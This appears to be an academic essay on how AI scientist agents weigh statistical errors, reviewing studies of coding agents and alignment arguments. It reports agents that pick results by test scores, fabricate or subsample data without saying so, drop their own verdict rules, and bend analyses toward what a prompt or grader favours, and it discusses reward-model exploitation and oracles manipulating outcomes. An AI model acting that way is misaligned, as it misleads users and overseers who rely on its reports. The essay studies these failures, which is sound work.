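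The evidence on thresholds comes mainly from models released in 2024 and 2025, and almost entirely from questions with known answers. GPT-5.6 Terra, the most recent model in these comparisons, was among those that came closest to using the thresholds they were given. Models may therefore be getting better at keeping their beliefs separate from the stakes in practice when they give single answers. The experiments show much less about questions nobody can answer yet, where an AI scientist would be most useful and its confidence would be hardest to check.

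## What training settles about method choice in AI scientists

An AI scientist that runs a whole study makes dozens of decisions about the cost of error, most of them before it has any probability to report, whereas a model that answers one question only has to decide whether to answer. Stating the losses at the start helps only if it affects the system's choice of data and models as well as the wording of its conclusion.

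### One study from question to write-up

In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had two coding agents, Claude Code (running Anthropic's Opus 4.7) and Codex (running OpenAI's GPT-5.5), test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Each agent carried out the whole study 20 times, without human help or memory of its earlier runs. The agents used survey data that 73 teams of human researchers had already analyzed to test the same hypothesis, and Alizadeh and colleagues compared the agents with 20 of those teams.

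Each run involves choosing how to measure the variables. "Immigration" can mean the share of immigrants in a country's population or the rate at which new ones arrive. "Support for social policy" can mean support for government action on any one of six issues, such as jobs, housing and health, or a single scale that combines them. Testing the six outcomes separately raises the risk that at least one result will be significant by chance. A combined scale reduces this risk but can hide an effect that is limited to support for action on housing.

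The agent also decides which countries to leave out. Claude Code used only the 13 countries from an earlier published study in 50 percent of its runs, compared with 30 percent for Codex and 25 percent for the human teams. Using fewer countries makes a study more likely to miss a real effect, but using more may lead the analyst to mistake some other difference between countries for an effect of immigration.

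The choice of statistical model involves a similar trade-off. Country fixed effects compare each country only with itself at other times. This prevents false positives caused by lasting differences between countries, but it discards much of the variation in the data, which makes a real effect harder to detect. Claude Code used fixed effects for both country and year in 75 percent of its runs, and Codex and the human teams did so in 50 percent.

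The agent then has to decide when to stop trying models. Claude Code produced between 14 and 107 estimates per run, with an average of 53. Codex produced between 2 and 58, with an average of 18, close to the human teams' average of 16. An agent that tries more models is less likely to overlook an effect but has more chances to find a spurious one.

Finally, the agent turns its estimates into a verdict. In six of its runs, Claude Code used a counting rule, such as supporting the hypothesis if at least four of the six outcomes had a negative coefficient with a p-value below 0.05. In one run, Codex supported the hypothesis if the coefficient on either of the two immigration measures was negative and significant. Both rules use the usual 5 percent level, but they give errors very different weights.

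Assume for simplicity that the tests are independent. If immigration has no effect, each coefficient has a 2.5 percent chance of being negative and significant. The four-of-six rule then gives a false positive about six times in a million, and the either-of-two rule about five times in a hundred. If a real effect raises that chance to 50 percent, the four-of-six rule misses the effect 66 percent of the time and the either-of-two rule 25 percent. An analyst who starts at even odds should therefore prefer the four-of-six rule only if a false positive is more than about eight times as bad as a false negative, but neither agent had been told how bad each error would be.

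Different parts of training could have shaped each choice.

| Choice | Training signal that could have shaped it |
|---|---|
| Measure | Published papers, which show what researchers in a field usually measure |
| Excluded data | Benchmark scores, if matching a published result earns points and the familiar sample is the surest way to match it |
| Model | Automatic checkers, which pass code that runs and so favor models that fit without trouble |
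| Stopping point | Time limits on scored tasks, which favor stopping early, or graders who reward thoroughness |
| Verdict and wording | Human or AI graders, who read the write-up and may prefer a clear finding |

These are only possibilities, because comparing finished systems can't show which part of training produced a habit. Imitating other researchers probably doesn't explain all of Claude Code's choices. Its main models included both immigration measures at once, which none of the 342 models from the sampled human teams did. In 90 percent of its plans, it also proposed repeating the analysis with each country left out in turn, which no human plan mentioned. Graders who reward thoroughness might have encouraged this habit. But extra models take an agent almost no effort to run, so a sensible analyst in its position might do the same.

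### Weightings that nobody chose

Even if an agent's verdict rule makes sense only for someone who thinks false positives are eight times as bad as false negatives, it may be that nobody made that judgment, as Magnus (2021) argues in *The scope of inductive risk*. He agrees that every belief carries inductive risk. But a hospital technician who prepares blood reports with standard devices and reagents may not know what trade-offs they involve, so the reports need not reflect the technician's values.

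Sometimes the values belong to an institution, or to people who set up a practice long ago, as with the conventional 5 percent significance level. Magnus borrows Per Wikman-Svahn's term *value inertia* for the way a lasting practice preserves past values. In other cases, an engineer on a deadline releases whatever works, other people copy it, and it becomes standard without anyone considering the risks.

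An AI scientist could acquire its weightings in any of these ways. Some defaults seem to have no deliberate choice behind them. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) found this in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, when they tested two open-source AI scientists, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They invented a task so that neither system could have seen it in training. The systems had to design programs that learn a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting strings of colored shapes. Two measures of accuracy were equally reasonable, one giving more weight to strings with many different shapes and the other to strings with many different colors.

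Luo and colleagues gave Agent Laboratory instructions that listed a shape measure and a color measure. They put errors in the test labels that lowered one score more than the other, so a system seeking a flattering result could have reported the higher one. When the instructions listed the shape measure first, Agent Laboratory used only that measure in all 20 runs. When they listed the color measure first, it used both measures in 17 runs and the shape measure alone in three. It used the shape measure alone even when that gave the lower score.

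No fixed preference between the two measures would explain a choice that depends on the order of a list. This is awkward for Winsberg's view that values are whatever preferences make a scientist's choices look rational, but Magnus can say that the study runs some risk of error and that the risk reflects nobody's values. List order also affected Agent Laboratory's choice of data. Luo and colleagues gave it 20 datasets in random order and told it to choose four. It chose the first four in 82 percent of the 945 runs in which it made a selection.

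Defaults also differ between language models. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran 4,946 analyses with four models on three datasets, fixing in advance which quantity each analysis should estimate. On two of the datasets, different models given the same instructions could differ substantially in how often they judged the hypothesis supported. A laboratory that switches to another supplier's model may therefore change, without noticing, how much evidence it requires to call a hypothesis supported.

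Some method choices are hard to find. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, gives an example from psychiatry, where specialists usually help decide which features of a brain scan a model should use, such as the thickness of the cortex. A neural network can instead construct its own features, and it may be difficult to tell whether they reflect anything that matters in psychiatry. If an AI scientist uses such a network for this step, it has chosen a measure that its logs may not record.

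### Selecting and grading results

Reporting only the best of many results can produce far more false positives than a study's stated threshold suggests. Both systems that Luo and colleagues tested have an internal scoring step that compares finished experiments and picks one to develop or report. This step should not use scores on the test data, which researchers set aside for a single final check. To see whether it did, Luo and colleagues took five experiments from each of 20 projects, ranked them by their results, and then reversed only the test scores, so that the experiment with the worst training and validation results had the best test result.

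Before the reversal, The AI Scientist v2 picked the top-ranked experiment in 82 percent of 200 trials and never picked the bottom-ranked one. Afterwards, it picked the top one in 31.5 percent and the bottom one in 49 percent. Agent Laboratory changed less. Its share of top picks fell from 78.5 to 43.5 percent, and its share of bottom picks rose from 1 to 10 percent.

In five of 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 also reported accuracies above the limit set by deliberate labeling errors, including two scores of 100 percent where the limit was 80. The system had used only part of the data or made up new data, and its papers sometimes didn't mention this. Picking the method with the best test score overstates accuracy more when the test set is small. If five methods each have a true accuracy of 70 percent, the best of the five will score about 70.5 percent on average on 10,000 test examples, but about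 75 percent on 100.

Training explains only part of this. The scoring step is part of the program built around the language model, and its developers could hide the test scores from it without retraining anything. Both systems also ran on models weaker than newer ones, so these rates may not apply to current AI scientists.

But the way people grade AI-written papers may preserve such habits. Luo and colleagues had a language model check projects for four kinds of flaw, each present in half of the projects. It was right 51 percent of the time when it saw only the paper, about as often as a coin toss, and 74 percent when it also saw the code and logs. If developers reward a system for papers that score well with a grader who sees only the paper, the reward can hardly favor honest selection and may favor whatever selection makes the papers look best.

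### What instructions change

If a system is separable in use, telling it that false positives are very harmful should lead it to adopt a stricter verdict rule, run a final check on unused data or gather more evidence. The experiments on instructions test this only indirectly, because the agents receive instructions about what to believe, what to look for or what someone hopes to find, not about how bad each error would be. Magnus points out that how good it would be for a claim to be true is different from how bad it would be to believe it if it were false.

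In one version of their experiment, Alizadeh and colleagues told the agents to explore defensible alternatives and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. Claude Code then supported the hypothesis in 18 of 20 runs, up from 2 under the neutral prompt. Yet the share of its estimates that were negative and significant rose only from 19 to 26 percent, which could be due to chance. Its methods changed a great deal, but the changes did little to produce the requested results. Ordinary linear regression fell from 60 to 22 percent of its models, and controls for the type of welfare system fell from 65 to 25 percent. Codex changed its methods in unrelated ways and supported the hypothesis in five runs, up from three.

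Alizadeh and colleagues attribute Claude Code's new verdicts mainly to plans that didn't state a rule for reaching one. This seems to be only part of the explanation, since by their count the number of such plans rose only from 9 to 12. Among the plans that did state a rule, none of 11 led to a verdict of support under the neutral prompt, but at least 6 of 8 did under the new one. Only two of the final write-ups under the new prompt quoted a rule from the plan, compared with ten under the neutral prompt. Claude Code seems to have written rules and then disregarded them when drawing its conclusions.

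Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found that instructions can also change the analysis itself. They gave agents opposing beliefs in a short paragraph and told all of them to analyze the data rigorously. One of their four questions was again whether immigration affects support for welfare. Each agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, fitted ten models in each of ten rounds and then chose one of the 100 to report. Agents with opposing beliefs got nearly the same results in the first round, but their results diverged in later rounds, and the final choice of model widened the gap. The gap reached 72 percent of that between human researchers with opposing views on the same question. A smaller gap remained even when Miao and colleagues shuffled the data so that immigration had no connection with attitudes to welfare.

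The agents' notes suggest how this happened. Two agents got almost the same small negative estimates from a simple regression. The agent with anti-immigration beliefs treated them as consistent evidence that immigration reduces support. The agent with pro-immigration beliefs suspected that they reflected differences between countries and added fixed effects. It can be reasonable to check a surprising result more carefully than an expected one, but someone who reads only the final report can't tell that an agent stopped checking once it had the answer it expected. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86 percent of the 160 reports from all four questions, and most human reviewers passed 78 percent of a sample of 40.

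Alizadeh and colleagues also told their agents to believe that immigration reduces support for social policy, and the average estimate hardly changed. Their result may differ from Miao and colleagues' partly because they averaged all the estimates in a run, while Miao and colleagues mainly compared the single models that agents chose to report. This can't fully explain the difference, because Miao and colleagues' agents with opposing beliefs had already diverged before the final choice. Miao and colleagues also compared two opposing beliefs instead of one belief with none, required ten rounds of revision and used an older model. Running their procedure on the newer models would help show which of these differences matters.

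Bertran and colleagues varied the strength of the instruction. Depending on the dataset, analyses supported the hypothesis 34 to 66 percentage points more often when agents were strongly encouraged to search for support than when they were told the hypothesis was implausible. Simply calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible made a modest difference. On two of the three datasets, the agents that searched for support also reported smaller p-values, so the instruction affected their analyses as well as their wording. An AI auditor rejected 57 percent of the runs with the strongest encouragement and 23 percent of those with neutral instructions. Removing the rejected runs narrowed the differences but did not eliminate them.

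In 640 sessions that Samuel Asher and colleagues ran, two coding agents refused an explicit request to produce significant results and called it misconduct. According to Miao and colleagues, though, two earlier studies showed that explicit prompting can get agents to inflate their estimates. Instructions can therefore affect the early choices in a study, but in these experiments they mostly pushed those choices toward a conclusion. It is not yet known whether an agent can adopt a different balance between the two errors and let the data determine the conclusion.

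### Skill, weighting or approval

Suppose an agent tries 50 analyses of data that contain no effect, finds one significant result and reports only that. The paper would look the same under any of three explanations. The agent may lack skill, not knowing that 50 independent tests at the 5 percent level have a 92 percent chance of producing at least one false positive. It may know this but implicitly weight the errors differently, treating a missed discovery as much worse than a false alarm. Or it may have learned that graders like clear findings, and so produce one to win their approval.

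Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, tried to separate a model's skill from its tendency to favor the result someone wants. They created artificial data on prices at 50 hospitals, 18 of them affected by a merger, so they knew the true effect. Fourteen language models analyzed the data, both with neutral instructions and with cues about the desired result. The models most likely to be right under neutral instructions often changed their conclusions most when given the cues. Lack of skill alone would not explain this. Allen and Peterson raise the possibility that the sophistication a good analyst needs also helps a model notice what its reader hopes for.

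A fuller test would use many artificial datasets, half of them containing an effect. Suppose an agent claims an effect in 80 of 100 datasets that have one and in 20 of 100 that don't. After a change in the prompt, those counts rise to 92 and 40. Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate a person's ability from their willingness to say yes. The method converts each rate to a z-score and takes the difference, called *d′*. Here *d′* is about 1.7 both times, so the agent distinguishes real effects from noise as well as before and only requires less evidence before claiming one. An agent with counts of 60 and 40 would have a *d′* of about 0.5, which indicates less skill.

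An agent might demand less evidence because of how it weighs errors, because it wants approval or, as with the cautious and skeptical agents, because its prior beliefs differ. Fixing the share of datasets that contain an effect, and telling the agent that share, would reduce the role of prior beliefs. The experimenter could then make one change at a time and see how it affects the amount of evidence the agent demands.

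| Change | If the agent lacks skill | If it has an implicit weighting | If it seeks approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the correct method | Choices improve | Little change | Little change |
| Reverse what the reader hopes to find | No consistent change | No change | Conclusions reverse |
| Let the grader see the logs as well as the paper | No change | No change | Hidden selection becomes rarer |
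| Reverse the stated losses but not the reader's hopes | No consistent change | Demand for evidence changes, if the agent accepts the new losses | Little change, unless the grader checks for it |

The explanations can also be true at the same time. An agent might follow stated losses only because it expects a grader to check, and go back to its old weighting when it thinks nobody will. Comparing runs with and without a visible grader would help detect this.

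The same approach could clarify a result from Luo and colleagues. The AI Scientist v2 spread its choices fairly evenly over five levels of difficulty when it saw only the names of the datasets. When it also saw the best previous score on each, 47 percent of its choices came from the easiest level. It may have been selecting for impressive results, or it may have mistaken high scores for a sign of a good dataset. An experimenter could test this by showing the scores as error rates, so that the easiest datasets had the lowest numbers. A system selecting for impressive results would still choose those datasets, while one that preferred high numbers would switch to the hardest.

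### Whether users can override the defaults

A default that comes from training may still be easy to override. For example, an AI scientist that normally uses a 5 percent significance level may use 1 percent when someone asks. Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented methods of one human team and let them depart from those methods where they thought it justified. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's own. Claude Code changed its methods substantially under a new prompt, which also suggests that its usual choices aren't fixed.

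However, users can override only the choices they know about, and an override works only if the system follows it. Luo and colleagues specified two measures of accuracy, but The AI Scientist v2 used neither in 16 of 40 runs. They also supplied code for loading the full data, but the system sometimes used only part of it. Miao and colleagues found similar gaps between agents with opposing beliefs even when they fixed in advance which quantity every agent should estimate.

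If an agent is easy to override, a user can ask it for a stricter threshold but can also push it toward a favorite conclusion without meaning to. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) gives the example of a senior researcher who tells an agent to make sure that a reproduction agrees with the published findings. If the results differ, the agent should say so, but the request encourages it to look for an analysis that agrees. Codex's verdicts hardly changed when the prompt asked for support, which is reassuring, but a system that resists bad instructions may also resist a user's legitimate request to weigh errors differently.

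An agent's own caution doesn't guarantee valid results either. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) argues that agents' self-corrections can't provide statistical guarantees against selective reporting, and proposes selective replay, a method to detect it and correct the results. Ordinary code that applies a rule the user fixed in advance is again a simpler safeguard for the verdict. It would probably have prevented most of the 16 extra verdicts of support, because Claude Code's estimates barely changed under the new prompt. But it would not have revealed which countries the agent left out, or whether another sample would have given a different answer.

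## What it would take to specify an AI scientist's values

A user can fix the rule for an AI scientist's final verdict in ordinary code, but nobody can write a rule for every choice that leads up to it. The system has to weigh errors itself when it makes those choices. Several writers on AI safety have given a general reason, which also applies to research, to doubt that training will teach a system to do this as people would want, however able it becomes.

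1. The world corrects a system's false beliefs, but it doesn't correct goals that people would not have wanted it to have.
2. A system's ability may therefore carry over to new situations better than its *alignment*, its agreement with what people want.
3. If a system's utilities are separable from its beliefs in training, making it able leaves the utilities open, and somebody has to specify them.
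4. If they are not separable, training for ability sets some of them, whether or not anybody chose them.
5. Either way, an able AI scientist may weigh errors badly unless somebody attends to how it weighs them.

### What the world corrects

The claim about feedback comes from *AGI Ruin* (2022) by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. He writes that when a system has a wrong belief, "reality hits back" at its predictions, and training corrects whatever produced them. A choice of utility function gets no such correction. Many utility functions are consistent, and a system can do well on every test its developers try while pursuing something they never intended.

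*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* gives two examples. In the first, a quirk in the training data teaches a model that the answers to logarithm problems nearly always begin with 2. When the model later designs a bridge, the simulated bridge behaves wrongly, and the model can look for the mistake and find it. In the second, training teaches a model to do things that seem nice, but also to make people dependent on it, because raters gave slightly higher scores to answers that did both. The model may notice both tendencies, but no failed calculation will show which one is the mistake, so it will keep or drop each according to what it already values.

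How an AI scientist weighs errors falls somewhere between these two cases. Suppose that checking a result takes one day, and that building on a false result wastes 20 days. If the agent's credence that the result is true is *p*, skipping the check wastes an expected (1 − *p*) × 20 days, so the agent should check whenever *p* is below 0.95. Because an agent will finish fewer projects if it never checks or checks everything, training that rewards completed projects should push it toward a threshold of about 0.95, even if nobody specifies one.

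But suppose the false result would also harm patients after the project ends, and that this harm is as bad as losing another 980 days. The agent should then check whenever *p* is below 0.999. The project's score doesn't count this harm, so training will leave the threshold at 0.95. Feedback from the world corrects how the agent weighs errors, but only for consequences that affect the agent's score. An agent trained this way would ignore consequences outside science because they never affected its score, whereas Dressel's ideal scientist ignores them on principle.

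### Whether ability generalizes further than alignment

Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, bases a forecast on the same premise. He expects AI systems at some point to become very capable in areas far from their training, which he calls a "sharp left turn", and expects their alignment to fail at about the same time. He argues that many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, so training tends to produce similar skills from many starting points. But what the system uses those skills for is a "free parameter", and nothing pulls it as strongly toward what the developers want.

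His main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favored people who left more descendants, but it produced people who enjoy food and sex for their own sake. When people came to understand reproduction well enough to pursue it deliberately, they invented condoms rather than making reproduction their overriding aim.

*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* adds that ability survives careless training better than alignment does. If developers accidentally train a model on the Spanish Wikipedia instead of weather records, the model will still learn something useful. A mistake in a penalty is harder to notice. If developers deduct one point for a false claim when they meant to deduct nine, the system will learn to demand too little evidence, but its ability may not suffer. In work by He and colleagues, for example, models learned to change when they answered, with hardly any effect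 on how many questions they could get right.

Evolution is a single case and a loose comparison. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, Byrnes (2025) instead imagines a designer who gives early humans hunger, curiosity and other drives, tests them in Africa, and returns 100,000 years later. She finds people playing video games indoors and taking drugs to suppress the appetite she gave them. The drives worked as she planned where she tested them, but people invented options she had never considered. Byrnes thinks human supervision could make a large difference, because developers can watch a system in a way the designer did not watch people. He thinks the danger depends on how long a system keeps discovering things and building on them without people reviewing each step. An AI scientist that carries out one study under review has much less room to surprise its developers than one that runs a laboratory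 for a year.

Millidge (2024), in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, argues the opposite, mainly on the ground that judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about. Developers often train one model with scores from another, called a reward model, which can work well even when it is only a small addition to a large language model. People also write about their values constantly, so a model trained on human text learns about them with almost no extra effort. Byrnes gives himself as an example of someone who has no idea how to make a super-plague but knows he is against it. A system could likewise have sound preferences about things that nobody can yet do.

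Research is a hard case for this argument, because judging a study can be as difficult as carrying one out. Given only the papers, Luo and colleagues' grader did about as well as chance at detecting flawed projects. Millidge also suggests that a system unsure whether something is good can assume that it is bad. That is sensible advice for an agent considering a drastic, unfamiliar act, but in Rudner's cases it is one particular way of weighing errors. If a system's credence that a drug is safe is 0.98, and withholding a safe drug is as bad as giving a toxic one, then withholding the drug has 49 times the expected loss of using it.

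Millidge's claim that capable models will understand what people value is more plausible. But if beliefs and utilities are separable, this understanding is part of a model's beliefs. A system might predict exactly how bad a physician would consider a missed side effect and still give that prediction no weight in its choices. Good understanding makes the specification much shorter, because developers could train the system to use whatever losses its user would give, without listing them. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* replies that developers must first instill this aim cleanly enough that it governs what the system does. Yamin and colleagues' models often moved only part of the way toward the costs they were given, which suggests that this was still difficult in 2025.

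*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* suggests that current systems offer some comfort. Even if they behave well because of drives quite unlike human ones, more powerful systems might behave at least as well for similarly strange reasons. If so, a user should care more about how an AI scientist behaves in unfamiliar cases than about whether it values what a human scientist would. None of these writers has measured whether ability or alignment generalizes further in research. The argument above depends only on the weaker claim that alignment *can* fall behind, and Millidge accepts something close to it, warning that a system trained directly against a weaker reward model may find and exploit the reward model's mistakes.

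### Values that change as a system learns

The argument's third and fourth steps assume that an agent's values are either separable from its beliefs or set along with them. Taylor (2024) defends an intermediate view in *The Obliqueness Thesis*. She starts from Nick Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Yudkowsky's strong form adds that building an intelligent agent to pursue a given goal involves no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. The *diagonality thesis*, Taylor's name for the opposite extreme, is that final goals converge as intelligence increases. Her *obliqueness thesis* is that diagonality and the strong form of orthogonality are both false. On her view, greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values without leading every agent to the same ones.

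In one argument, Taylor notes that the same choices fit many pairs of probabilities and utilities, as with the cautious and skeptical agents. If intelligence affects beliefs, and an observer can redescribe a difference in belief as a difference in values, it would be odd if intelligence didn't affect values too. She considers this one of her weaker arguments, and it is, because two descriptions of an agent can fit its choices equally well even if only one matches how the agent works.

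She puts more weight on the limits of real agents. No agent can do exact Bayesian reasoning in a complicated world, so an agent of modest intelligence will have inconsistent beliefs and preferences. As it becomes more intelligent, it has reason to remove the inconsistencies, since others could exploit them to take its money. Removing them will change its values. Smolin and Wilder's finding that stronger models apply thresholds more consistently fits this view, though it concerns thresholds that users supplied, not the models' own goals.

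Taylor models a limited reasoner as *logical induction*, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by running a market in which programs bet on them. Some statements can never be proved or disproved, and their probabilities resemble tastes in that they could settle at many different values. But these probabilities also change as beliefs do, when the algorithm reasons further and makes them fit its other probabilities. Taylor sees no clean way to divide the algorithm's state into a part that learning changes and a part that it doesn't.

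Her most useful argument for the case of an AI scientist is that people state their values in terms of the things they believe exist, and research changes those beliefs. Suppose a hospital tells the system that missing a malignant tumor is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. The system then discovers that "malignant" covers two diseases, and that only a quarter of the tumors belong to the one that spreads. Perhaps the hospital's figure was an average, in which case missing a spreading tumor is 80 times as bad as a false alarm and missing the other kind does no harm. Or perhaps the hospital would still say 20 for both, because patients with either disease want to know. The discovery has made the old instruction ambiguous, and the system cannot learn what the new one should be by studying tumors further.

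Taylor doesn't claim her arguments are rigorous. She guesses that values come within "3 degrees" of converging completely as intelligence grows, but admits she isn't sure what question this answers. In a comment on her essay, Wei Dai replied that alignment matters as much as ever unless all advanced systems end up with the same values. The argument about AI scientists holds for the same reason. If values are oblique, a developer can't just specify them separately or rely on training to settle them. Someone still has to attend to them, and revisit the specification whenever the system learns something that changes what the specification means.

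### What a specification has to cover

Even if an AI scientist's values can be separated from its beliefs, they may take many numbers to specify. In the example of the two screening tests, the single number *M* had to sum up everything that might follow from releasing a toxic drug. Suppose a study's conclusion could have ten possible effects, each of which either happens or doesn't. There are 1,024 combinations, and a full utility function needs a number for each. If the effects add up, ten weights are enough, but somebody has to decide that they do. An omnipredictor can serve users with many different loss functions, but the users still have to specify those functions themselves.

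Training can settle how a system weighs errors without settling it well. Benchmarks that give no credit for "I don't know" teach a confidence threshold of zero for answering, which hardly anyone would defend. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* points out that human raters may reward agreeableness more than sincerity. If they do, a model that cared only about telling the truth would score lower than one that pleased its raters, and training would select against it. Sometimes the result will be good, as when long projects teach an agent to check results at a sensible rate. But evidence that training has settled an AI scientist's weighting is a reason to measure it, since a user can't assume that anyone else has.

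An AI scientist could weigh research errors exactly as its users wished and still have bad final goals. Two systems might both require a credence of 0.999 before they clear a drug, one to protect patients and the other to protect the manufacturer's share price. They will agree about every batch but may disagree about whether to publish evidence of a side effect that nobody else has noticed. Soares describes Yudkowsky's problem of an AI that must put two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate and then do nothing else. An evidential threshold determines when the system may conclude that the strawberries match, but it gives the system no reason to make them match or to stop afterward. A system that cares only about being right even has a reason to keep checking forever.

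### Four ways to supply the values

Several proposals describe how a scientist, human or artificial, could get its values from other people. They differ in who would supply the values and in how separable those values must be from the scientist's beliefs.

| Approach | Who supplies the values | What has to be separable |
|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI | People who use its probabilities | Beliefs from goals, in training and in use |
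| User's brief | The user, before the study | The weighing of errors from beliefs, in use |
| Developers' documents | The developer, through training | Nothing, unless users may adjust the values |
| Public participation | Affected people, during the study | Very little |

In 2025, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed "Scientist AI", a system with no goals of its own that would explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories to account for observations, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system could also serve as a guardrail for other AI systems by estimating the probability that a proposed action would cause serious harm and blocking the action if that probability was too high. This design is close to Jeffrey's division of labor.

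If it worked, it would avoid much of the problem of final goals. But people would still have to make value judgments wherever they used the system. The limit at which the guardrail blocks an action is an evidential threshold, and somebody has to define "serious harm" and choose which questions to study. Suppose a laboratory can run only one of two conclusive assays. One would show which of two equally likely mechanisms a drug works by, though the answer wouldn't affect how the drug is used. The other would show whether the drug is toxic, which has a probability of 0.05. A system that chose the assay with the higher expected information would study the mechanism, which yields 1 bit, compared with about 0.29 for toxicity. Yet if discarding a safe drug counts as a loss of 1 and releasing a toxic one as a loss of 10, the toxicity assay reduces the expected loss from 0.5 to zero, while the mechanism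 assay leaves it unchanged.

Taylor's more basic worry is that designs based on a simple division between beliefs and values tend to break down as developers add computing power. In one of her examples, an oracle, a system meant only to answer questions, manipulates events to make its predictions come true. Her examples are mostly theoretical, and Bengio and his colleagues excluded goals from their design to prevent such failures. Nobody can say whether they have succeeded until someone builds a very capable version. The conflict between the pacemaker maker and the toy maker would arise in a weaker version, because a limited model's training score determines whose distinctions it learns.

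Wendy Parker proposed in 2024 that the people who will use a piece of research should give the scientists a brief that says, among other things, which kind of error they would rather the scientists risked. Winsberg objects that such a preference is no use without a weight that says how strong it is. In a variation on his truck example, the adviser has to choose between two brands of speed detector, Acme and Vandelay, and knows that Acme gives higher readings. The pedestrian has asked the adviser to err on the side of safety. Winsberg argues that this doesn't settle which detector to use unless the pedestrian puts safety above everything else, which hardly anybody does.

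Suppose, to use invented figures, that the Acme reading implies a 1 in 1,000 chance that the truck will hit the pedestrian, and the Vandelay reading a 1 in 10,000 chance. Someone who thinks being hit is 500 times as bad as missing the chance to cross should cross on either reading, and someone who thinks it is 50,000 times as bad should wait on either. The choice of detector matters only for people whose figure is between about 1,000 and 10,000. All of these people could sincerely ask the adviser to err on the side of safety, so Winsberg is right that the request isn't enough. But a rough weight can be enough. If the adviser knows that someone considers being hit "at least 20,000 times as bad", that person should wait on either reading.

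A brief could therefore give a range for each weight, and an AI scientist could ask the user whenever a choice depended on where in that range the user's own weight fell. This is difficult because there are many weights. Winsberg imagines users who want a model of vaccination to include race so that it can reveal racial disparities, unless including it does too much damage to the population's overall health. The modelers then need to know how much damage those users would accept. The AI scientist would also have to recognize which of its dozens of choices depended on the brief, but the agents that Alizadeh and colleagues tested often did not even state their rule for reaching a verdict.

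Information could also go from scientists to readers. Kevin Elliott and Daniel McKaughan propose that scientists disclose enough about their values for readers to work out what they would have concluded using their own values. Winsberg warns that disclosing methods is a poor substitute. If the adviser says only that the other detector would have reversed the advice, a pedestrian who knows nothing about detectors learns very little. An AI scientist's logs have the same drawback. The AI scientist would help readers more by stating in its report that the conclusion reverses for anyone who considers a false alarm more than, say, three times as bad as a miss.

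AI companies already publish long descriptions of how they want their models to behave, and use them in training. These documents cover far more than the weighing of errors, including honesty, harm and whose instructions come first. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models relies mostly on the model's good judgment in weighing such considerations, and adds a few absolute prohibitions. OpenAI's Model Spec has included a rough ranking of answers, from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

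Few official statements about how a model weighs errors are as explicit as this ranking, but it doesn't set the size of the penalties. A penalty of 1 point for a confident wrong answer and a penalty of 99 points both fit it, though they imply very different thresholds of evidence. The size has to come from examples, graders or the model's own interpretation. A general assistant may need this flexibility because its users range from students to surgeons, but a laboratory can't learn from the document how its AI scientist treats a doubtful tissue slide.

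A document also works only through training. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* argues that a model that truly had the values described in such a constitution would pass up some chances to score well, and could therefore lose out to a model that took them all. The essay offers no measurements to support this prediction, but the prediction still gives developers a reason to test whether a model follows the document when no grader is checking. Publishing the document also lets outsiders object to the values in it.

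Winsberg leans, with many reservations, toward involving the people the research will affect. If the values behind a choice are too complicated to write down, those people could help make the choice. The pedestrian would discuss the detectors with the adviser and take part in the final decision about whether it was safe to cross. For the South African model of alcohol prices, researchers could assemble a "minipublic", a small panel of citizens, to consider questions such as whether to divide the population into fifths or tenths. The panel could ask for tenths without stating how much each rand matters to the poorest people, so this approach hardly requires separating beliefs from values.

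Winsberg lists serious obstacles. Only the modelers understand the options, so they have to explain them to the panel, and their explanations may reflect their own values. If the panel then disagrees with the modelers, it isn't clear whose view should prevail. AI scientists would ease one practical problem, since they can rerun a study with tenths in place of fifths and show a panel what changes. But an agent that had learned to seek approval, or that favored one conclusion, could make the problem of explanation worse by describing the options in a way that led the panel to the agent's own choice. A panel's decision about one study also doesn't settle the next one, and an AI scientist might finish hundreds of studies while the panel considered a single model.

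### Whether scientists should weigh social consequences at all

All four approaches bring social consequences into research at some point. *A consequence oriented critique of the argument from inductive risk* argues, out of concern for society, that individual scientists should not be the ones to consider them. Rudner's followers ask scientists to work out what social decisions their results might affect and then assess every consequence of those decisions, which scientists have no particular skill at doing. The paper allows that the argument from inductive risk is stronger in some contexts, and urges philosophers to say clearly whether they mean individual scientists or larger units.

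This objection is a good reason not to let an AI scientist decide for itself how much patients matter. It favors systems that report probabilities, and briefs or panels that leave the decision to others. It can change who sets the weights that the laboratory uses, but it can't remove the weighing of errors from the research. Choosing between the two screening tests trades one error against the other even if nobody in the laboratory thinks about patients.

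The difference between individuals and larger units also matters more for AI. When one human laboratory has an unusual idea of how much evidence is enough, laboratories with different habits can challenge its results. If a thousand laboratories use the same model, they may all share its defaults, and then none will have the different habits needed to notice when those defaults are unusual. The company that trained the model would then have set the standard of evidence for a whole field, quite possibly without meaning to.
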